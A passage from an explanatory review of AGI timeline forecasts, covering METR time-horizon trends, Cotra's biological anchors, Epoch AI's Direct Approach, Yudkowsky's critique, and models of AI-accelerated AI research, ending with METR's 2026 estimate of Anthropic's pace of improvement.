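A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. When E grows at a constant rate, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experiments also take constant shares of all research compute, it follows that:

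growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows for each 1% increase in effective compute. They estimate γ at 0.454, which implies that ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold if methods stay the same. They take λ/β to be about 0.95, so if compute for experiments also grows tenfold, better methods eventually raise the gain to 7.7-fold.

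They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in compute but use nearly the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The largest models fell slightly below the line, perhaps because their developers had not increased the training data along with the model size. The researchers call the evidence limited, and most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks.

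The forecast delay for month-long tasks is four years at 50% reliability but seven at 80%, because more doublings in task length remain at 80% when growth in OpenAI's compute slows in about 2028. For example, suppose that task length doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. If a milestone at 50% reliability is three doublings away in 2028, it arrives 21 months later than it would have without the slowdown. The same milestone at 80% reliability is 5.3 doublings away, so it arrives 37 months later.

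The pace in 2026 makes these delays less likely. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, models would reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2027, before the projected slowdown, and at an 80% success rate in early 2028. The slowdown would mainly affect longer tasks.

The recent trend is also a problem for the theory. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, but on METR's revised suite the horizon has grown about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period. Unless compute growth sped up as much, something else contributed. Their model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do research improve AI ever faster without more compute. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. AI systems that do research could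 multiply much faster than human staff, which would further weaken the link between compute and the horizon.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Most jobs involve other people, changing circumstances and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, which suggests that models will reach a given level of performance later on messier tasks but improve about as fast, although even the messier half was scored automatically.

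How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the project. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to repair METR's own software as its maintainers did, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. A ten-hour horizon might therefore correspond to between half an hour and two hours of work by someone who knows the project well.

Horizons vary even more between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but growing about as fast. If horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

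Models have also lagged on tasks that require judgement. In the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

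In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap using OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses horizons inferred from ECI scores, so errors in that conversion may account for part of the gap.

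A factor of 33 is five doublings. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, a forecaster who wanted month-long tasks at 80% reliability on real work would need 2.1 doublings for the length, 2.3 for the reliability and 5 for the messiness. AI would then reach such tasks in late 2029 at four months per doubling and early 2032 at seven, compared with 2027 without the corrections for reliability and messiness. These dates assume that the gap stays constant, but Naam finds that it widened between June and October 2026. Four months of data are too few to show whether that will continue. If it did, progress on real work would follow a slower trend, and a fixed correction would give dates that were too early.

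### Which horizon would count as AGI?

Researchers have not agreed on a horizon that would count as AGI. Richard Ngo proposed the term "one-month AGI" for an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month to do a task. Ngo expects such an AI could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. A one-month horizon on METR's tasks is a much weaker achievement, because it covers only software and research and requires success only half the time.

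A longer target, such as a working year of 2,000 hours, gives a later date. That is 5.6 doublings beyond 40 hours, so AI would reach it in mid-2028 if task length doubles every four months, or at the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. Some forecasters may consider this target unnecessarily strict, because most jobs don't consist of a single year-long task. Others may think even a year is too short for research or running a business.

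Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon the best measure available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The project uses it to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One difficulty is that an AGI's horizon might be infinite. If an AI could do any task at least as reliably as a person, its success rate might never fall below 50%, however long the task. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings would have to get faster. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many would fit into 40 months.

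METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But the two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart at first. Four doublings take 16 months if each takes four months, and just under 14 if each after the first is 10% shorter than the one before. That difference is much smaller than the error in METR's recent measurements.

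## Forecasts that convert training compute into a date

Trends in benchmark scores and time horizons show how fast AI is improving, but a forecaster still has to guess which score or horizon would count as AGI. In an older approach, forecasters estimate how much compute a developer would need to train AGI, then work out when a developer could afford it.

### Anchoring the requirement to the brain

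The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, rather than AGI. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce a brain.

One estimate of the training compute counts the operations a human brain performs in a lifetime. A brain that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ by the age of 32. Cotra's median for this anchor is much higher, at 10²⁸, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another estimate counts the operations performed by all animal nervous systems over evolution. If about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, with nervous systems the size of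 a worm's on average, they would have performed about 10⁴¹ operations since the first neurons evolved.

Most of Cotra's weight went to a third approach, which estimates the cost of training a neural network as powerful as a brain:

training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of training examples the model needs. H is the "effective horizon", the length of each example in subjective seconds. The horizon measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped.

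Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, because 2020 designs seemed less sophisticated than natural ones. A network of that power, built like existing ones, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With α at about 0.8, it would need roughly 10¹³ examples. If each lasted 3 × 10⁴ seconds, about a working day, training would take 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10³³ operations. Cotra's median for horizons of this kind is ten times higher, probably because she combined whole ranges of values instead of using one central value for each.

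The horizon, or how long a model waits for feedback, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a business might wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, so she split this approach into three anchors.

| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
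|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights, and the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI. Cotra also lowered the probability of any requirement below 10²⁷ operations and ruled out anything below 10²³, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

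### From a requirement to 2050

The requirement assumes 2020 training methods, but methods improve. Effective compute accounts for this improvement. It is the number of operations a developer uses, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If 2030 methods need a tenth of the compute that 2020 methods needed for the same performance, a run of 10²⁸ operations in 2030 has an effective compute of 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms.

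Effective compute grows when developers spend more, chips get cheaper, or methods improve. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years.

A simplified version of the calculation uses only the hours-to-days anchor. AlphaStar's 10²³ operations cost about $1 million. If prices fell fourfold by 2025, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ operations then, and a fourfold gain in efficiency would make that 1.6 × 10²⁷ in 2020 terms. After that, spending grows 1.41-fold a year, and operations per dollar and efficiency each grow 1.32-fold, for a combined growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ operations is 19 million times the 2025 figure, so it would take about 19 years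 to reach, until 2044.

Cotra's full calculation covered all the anchors and set limits on each trend. For instance, spending on one run could not exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when data or testing might cause delays, and underestimated it in the distant future, when researchers might have found a cheaper route.

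### The Direct Approach

Comparisons between a brain and a language model are hard to check. In 2023, Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which uses the scaling law for loss instead. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and has to decide whether a human scientist or a language model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs.

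The link to loss comes from probability theory. In the Chinchilla formula, E is the loss of a perfect predictor, so L − E measures how much worse the model predicts human text than is possible. It is also the average amount of evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge, measured as a change in the natural logarithm of the odds. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, or ln 9 = 2.20 in total. The number of tokens required is therefore

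k = φ × ln 9 / (L − E)

For an ideal judge, φ is 1. Humans miss much of the evidence, so the method gives them a larger φ. A judge who could use only a tenth of the evidence would have a φ of 10.

The refit of Chinchilla's formula puts Chinchilla's loss 0.157 above the floor, so an ideal judge would need 14 tokens to identify the model. Suppose that a typical paper has 10,000 tokens, that φ is 10, and that a model counts as competent when a judge can't identify it within one paper. The gap L − E would then have to shrink to 0.0022, a 71-fold reduction from Chinchilla's. In the refit, each tenfold increase in compute divides the gap by 1.5 if the developer splits the compute well between parameters and data. Reaching 0.0022 would therefore take 10.4 such increases, for a total of about 10³⁴ operations.

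Epoch AI treated this kind of estimate as an upper bound on the training compute needed, because a model might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly, or transform the economy in some other way. Reinforcement learning is another reason to treat the estimate as an upper bound, since it rewards results instead of imitation. Epoch AI combined the bound with projections of efficiency, spending and hardware, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

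The method's weakest assumption is that a model is as competent as a human if its output can't be told from a human's. This is fairly convincing for an ideal judge, who would notice a faked result or a subtle error in a proof. It is much less convincing when φ is used to account for a human judge, who could miss the evidence that matters. For example, a model's paper can read like a scientist's but report an experiment that would never work. Loss also averages over all tokens, so the few that contain a discovery hardly affect it.

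The result is also sensitive to its inputs. Nobody has measured φ for this task, and raising it from 10 to 100 in the example would lower the required compute by a factor of about 400,000. The calculation depends on a gap of 0.0022 above the floor, but the published and refitted estimates of the floor differ by 0.127. With the published constants, the same example requires about 10³⁷ operations, almost a thousand times more than with the refit. Convergence Analysis also reports that correcting the constants makes the forecast date earlier.

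### The rate that biological anchors got wrong

By 2026, most forecasters thought a median of 2050 looked late. The blogger Scott Alexander examined why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), using John Crox's comparison from a year earlier of the growth Cotra expected with Epoch AI's later measurements. Crox also checked Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up research.

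In both models, effective compute grows about 3.6-fold a year. This is faster than the 2.5-fold in the calculation above, probably because Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. The measured rate was 10.7-fold, from 3.6-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency. Over six years, the difference between the modelled and measured rates compounds to a factor of about 700.

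Cotra predicted spending and chip prices well. About three-quarters of the error in her forecast, on a logarithmic scale, came from efficiency, which she expected to rise by about 30% a year when the measured rate was 200%. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown examined six image-recognition models. The best model of 2019 matched the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012, with 44 times less compute, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow test such as image recognition but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

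That argument was reasonable, but it led Cotra to adjust the estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that measured efficiency gains can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, but much more room for improvement remained at the frontier. Even the unadjusted halving time of 16 months was too slow, since it implies growth of only 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' more recent estimate, about sixfold a year, is higher still.

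Whether efficiency grows threefold or sixfold a year matters less than Cotra's error did, but it can still move the date by more than a year. The anchor for the shortest horizons is 10³², and the one for evolution is 10⁴¹, nine orders of magnitude higher. The number of years effective compute takes to grow that much is nine divided by the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the yearly growth factors for compute and efficiency. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, this is 9/(0.65 + 0.48), or 8.0 years. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, it is 9/(0.65 + 0.78), or 6.3 years.

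| Yearly growth in compute | Efficiency 1.3-fold | Efficiency threefold | Efficiency sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 11.7 years | 8.0 years | 6.3 years |
| Twofold | 21.7 years | 11.6 years | 8.3 years |
| None | 79 years | 18.9 years | 11.6 years |

At the 2.5-fold growth in effective compute that Cotra expected after 2025, covering the same distance would take about 23 years. The choice of anchor therefore matters much less at recent growth rates than it did in her forecast.

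The updated forecast starts from a training run of 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026. That run is equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 2020 terms if efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, or 5 × 10³⁰ if it has risen sixfold a year. The dates below assume that compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year.

| Anchor | Efficiency threefold a year | Efficiency sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of seconds to minutes, 10³² | 2029 | 2027 |
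| Horizon of hours to days, 3 × 10³⁴ | 2031 | 2029 |
| Horizon of weeks to years, 10³⁷ | 2034 | 2031 |
| All of evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2037 | 2034 |

These dates depend on the anchors being accurate. Under either efficiency estimate, effective compute already exceeds the median for the human-lifetime anchor, but AI has not yet had an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, which is evidence against that anchor.

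Alexander also thinks the evidence rules out the shortest horizons, because METR has found that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet is not AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the experience a model needs in training. Developers train language models mostly to predict the next token, and the best can now complete software tasks that take a person a week. This suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over to long tasks, which was Cotra's main argument for the anchor that Alexander rejects.

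### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency treats the two as independent. Researchers had questioned this assumption by late 2025, because many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson illustrates the problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), using invented numbers for a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The design might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and be four times as efficient as the older design at 10²⁵.

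If a developer adopted this design at 10²⁰ operations and then only scaled it up, the design's advantage would grow from 1.1-fold to fourfold. A forecaster would record the increase as algorithmic progress, although more compute had caused it. If compute stopped growing, this part of the efficiency gain would stop too. The bottom row of the table of growth rates is therefore probably too optimistic, because it holds compute constant while efficiency keeps rising threefold or sixfold.

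Scale dependence may also help explain why the AlexNet study gave such a low rate. The study measured how much compute newer methods needed to match a small model from 2012, a scale at which methods that work best in large models would show little of their benefit. The same problem affects any measurement of efficiency from small experiments, the only kind most researchers outside the large companies can afford.

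How much this distorts forecasts depends on how researchers take the measurement. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare methods every few months at roughly their current scale, so little of the growth in compute gets counted as better methods. Outsiders could check this only if companies published the comparisons.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. He concluded that training compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders expected. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a further clarification that the figure includes RL.

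A forecaster who looked only at compute would have ranked many of these models below those from the largest training runs of early 2026 and missed much of the year's progress.

A forecast that uses effective compute may give the same date even if outsiders misjudge a model's training compute. Suppose they believed that a company's best model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 and 3 × 10²⁶ in 2026, and that its abilities implied a 100-fold increase in effective compute. They would attribute tenfold to compute and tenfold to efficiency, or about 3.2-fold a year each. If the 2026 model really used 10²⁶ operations, compute grew only 3.3-fold over the two years and efficiency grew 30-fold, or 5.5-fold a year. Effective compute still grew 100-fold, so a simple extrapolation would give the same date. But more of the growth would have come from better methods, so a shortage of chips or electricity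 would delay that date less.

The disclosure also implies that there is more room to scale up. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how fast single training runs have grown. But they suggest that Anthropic could afford much larger runs than most of those behind its 2026 models.

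Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, but the exceptions may be the most important ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, commented on backslashN's post that the statement would be consistent with Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, exceeding 10²⁶. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models and now thinks that was too high, though the guess assumed lower-precision arithmetic, so the numbers are hard to compare. Nesov also suggests that one Opus model may have learned partly from the outputs of a larger one, in which case the smaller model's training run would not include all the compute that produced its abilities.

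Anthropic's statement also matters for regulation, because some laws apply only to models above a compute threshold. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one it supported earlier, because the higher threshold would miss some capable models.

### Chips, power and text

A forecast that extends growth in compute also needs an estimate of how long that growth can last. Chip production and energy could support the recent pace until about 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the nine-orders example, at least half of the increase would happen by then. If compute grew only twofold a year after that, the total time would rise from 8.0 to 9.8 years with threefold annual gains in efficiency, and from 6.3 to 7.0 years with sixfold gains. Both delays would be longer if the efficiency gains came from scale-dependent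 methods, because slower growth in compute would also slow those gains.

The compute to train Cotra's brain-sized network may become affordable well before enough text exists. The network has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, so at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter it would need 6,000 trillion tokens. That is over 4,000 times as many as Chinchilla used, and the supply of web text grows only slowly. Training the network this way would take about 10³¹ operations, close to Cotra's estimate for short horizons.

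Developers can repeat text, generate it with other models, or do more of the training with RL. Each option changes the relation between compute and ability on which the forecast is based. A shortage of text would delay the model Cotra described, but not necessarily AGI, since nobody has shown that AGI needs a network of that size.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue, rejects the whole method. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted AGI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AGI did not follow.

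According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how quickly knowledge of algorithms improves, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of that knowledge. A forecaster can plot only the first, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast, however carefully the forecaster studies the brain. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050, probably through a method that Cotra's calculation did not describe.

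Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that every forecast puts AGI thirty years away. Cotra's median in 2020 was exactly thirty years away. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that psychology had determined the answer and that the adjustable inputs had been chosen to fit it.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's calculation estimates when one expensive route to AGI becomes affordable, and doesn't assume that AGI will come from scaling up 2020 methods. By then, he argued, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the result is a soft upper bound. Karnofsky also thought the fit with Platt's law was loose, since people who used the same report had reached medians from 15 to 40 years away. He found Moravec's forecast impressive compared with the common view in 1988 that AGI wasn't worth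 thinking about.

Yudkowsky replied to the upper bound by arguing that the compute-heavy route might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. That prediction has done badly, since loss has continued to fall and models built by pretraining and RL have gone far beyond GPT-4. Alexander also points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, and Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, one of the two quantities he had said nobody could plot.

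The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed the same weakness in passing while arguing that the forecast depended mainly on computers continuing to get cheaper. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied heavily on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who expected faster algorithmic progress, objected that Cotra had entered efficiency and compute prices as single values instead of ranges. This made the forecast too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

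These errors do not undermine Karnofsky's defence, because an upper bound of 2050 is compatible with AGI in 2030. But it is also compatible with AGI in almost any other year before 2050, so it is little help in planning for a particular decade. Karnofsky also did not treat the date purely as a bound. His own median was around 2060, later than Cotra's, because he thought such a dramatic claim needed strong evidence.

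## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve at a steady rate. But AI now helps with the research that raises efficiency, so better AI leads to better methods, which lead to better AI. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress keeps getting faster even without extra chips, but if it is weak, the speedup is temporary.

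### The condition for runaway growth

The main forecasting models use versions of an equation that economists developed for research in general:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × E^μ / A^β

This is the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for time horizons, with research labour, L, added. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, E is compute for experiments, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. k is a constant. Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and μ measures how much extra experiments help.

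Suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour L grows in proportion to efficiency A. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, which means that doubling research labour more than doubles efficiency in the long run.

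The table shows two cases with invented values. In both, λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if β = 0.8 | Months if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 11.2 | 4.0 |
| 5th | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 10th | 39.0 | 1.7 |
| All ten | 182 | 35 |

If β is 0.8, doubling the labour eventually raises efficiency only 1.5-fold, and a thousandfold gain takes 15 years. If β is 0.3, doubling the labour eventually raises efficiency 3.2-fold, and the same gain takes less than three years. In that case the equation gives infinite efficiency after 46 months, so some limit it leaves out would have to stop the process earlier.

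In practice, companies also keep buying chips, which sustains progress even when the feedback loop is weak. The equation may overstate the value of labour, because a researcher without chips to test ideas on soon runs out of useful work. It may also understate this value, because it includes only the number of AI researchers, not the greater capability of newer ones.

### Davidson's model and GATE

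Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model begins, like Cotra's, with an estimate of the training compute AGI requires. It divides AI research into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. A central input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. If the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing it would take four years. Each task AI automated along the way would shorten that time by speeding up the search for better methods.

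With Davidson's original settings, the model forecast AGI in 2040. Versions updated for the faster growth since then give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of automation, gives 2034 with its median settings. It sets the compute requirement in a similar way to Davidson's model, so both still depend on the comparison with the brain.

### The AI Futures Model

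The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 is anchored to METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, instead of the brain. Its first milestones are the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, followed by Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is the milestone closest to AGI, but it sets a higher bar than AGI for office work and excludes physical work. Superintelligence is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are of the median professional.

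A forecaster first chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, initially chose three years at 80% reliability. The model then estimates how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon, based on how quickly time horizons and effective compute have grown recently. One parameter lets later doublings of the time horizon need less effective compute than earlier ones. Like Cotra's forecast, this produces a compute requirement, but it is based on recent test results.

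The model then simulates how fast the company gets there. Automated coding lets researchers run more experiments, until they run short of compute. AI can also improve research taste, or judgement about what to study, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments to get research effort, which replaces L^λ × E^μ in the equation above. The resulting gain in efficiency raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste.

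Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises taste by a fixed number of standard deviations, relative to human researchers. If that number is one, and each standard deviation makes an experiment 1.5 times as valuable, then taste is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.18. With a fixed number of experiments, progress accelerates only if β is below 0.18. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity because neither faster coding nor extra chips contribute to it.

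AI has little effect on a company's average taste while it outperforms only the weakest researchers, but the effect grows quickly once AI is better than most of the staff. The model also uses an estimate of how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one. Eli Lifland put this at 3.7 until August 2026, when he raised it to 4.

What happens after the Automated Coder depends largely on the estimates of taste, β and the compute available for experiments. In some simulations, superintelligence follows the Superhuman AI Researcher within months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more compute. With Lifland's original settings, superintelligence had a 26% chance of following the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help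 with designing and making chips.

Lifland's personal median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085.

### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model for METR does without full coding automation and superhuman research taste, which produce the fastest results in the AI Futures Model. It describes the automated share of AI research, f, with a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, C:

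f = 1 / (1 + (C₅₀/C)^v)

C₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. Kwa guesses that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, which gives a range for v. By the same formula, going from 50% to 99% takes between a thousand and about 250 million times as much. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would take three years at the low end and more than eight at the high end.

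How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the last few percent of tasks. If AI did 90% of the tasks instantly, researchers could focus on the other 10% and finish up to 10 times as fast. If it did 99%, they could finish up to 100 times as fast.

The median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. Kwa calls the assumptions deliberately conservative and concludes that very powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s even without the fastest feedback.

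### Three revisions in 2026

During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 in January to the end of 2029 in August. In 2026, the group moved its dates earlier three times.

The April revision responded mainly to METR's new measurements. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so capable.

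Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and roughly 2.4 hours at 80%. Starting from the 80% figure, a simple extrapolation reaches three working years (6,000 hours) after 11.3 doublings, in April 2031 if each takes 5.5 months. It reaches one working year after 9.7 doublings, in May 2029 if each takes four months. Kokotajlo's medians were earlier, at late 2029 before the revision and mid-2028 after it, because the full model includes AI's help with research and can make later doublings easier.

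By August, the group had doubts about relying on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on revenue and another based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They came to prefer the uplift method because they thought they could more reliably estimate how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

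In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

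The current uplift is uncertain. METR's study of developers found between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. With Kokotajlo's other two values, an uplift of 1.2 in August gives May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027. This wide gap in uplift moves the date by only 20 months because growth is exponential.

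| Forecast of the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasts behind the August medians cover a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Their co-author Brendan Halstead had a median of January 2029. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, with no deliberate slowdown.

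### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The November revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

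The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models might be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies'.

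Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit an unchanged rate of progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Including Anthropic's internal models makes a lasting acceleration much more plausible.

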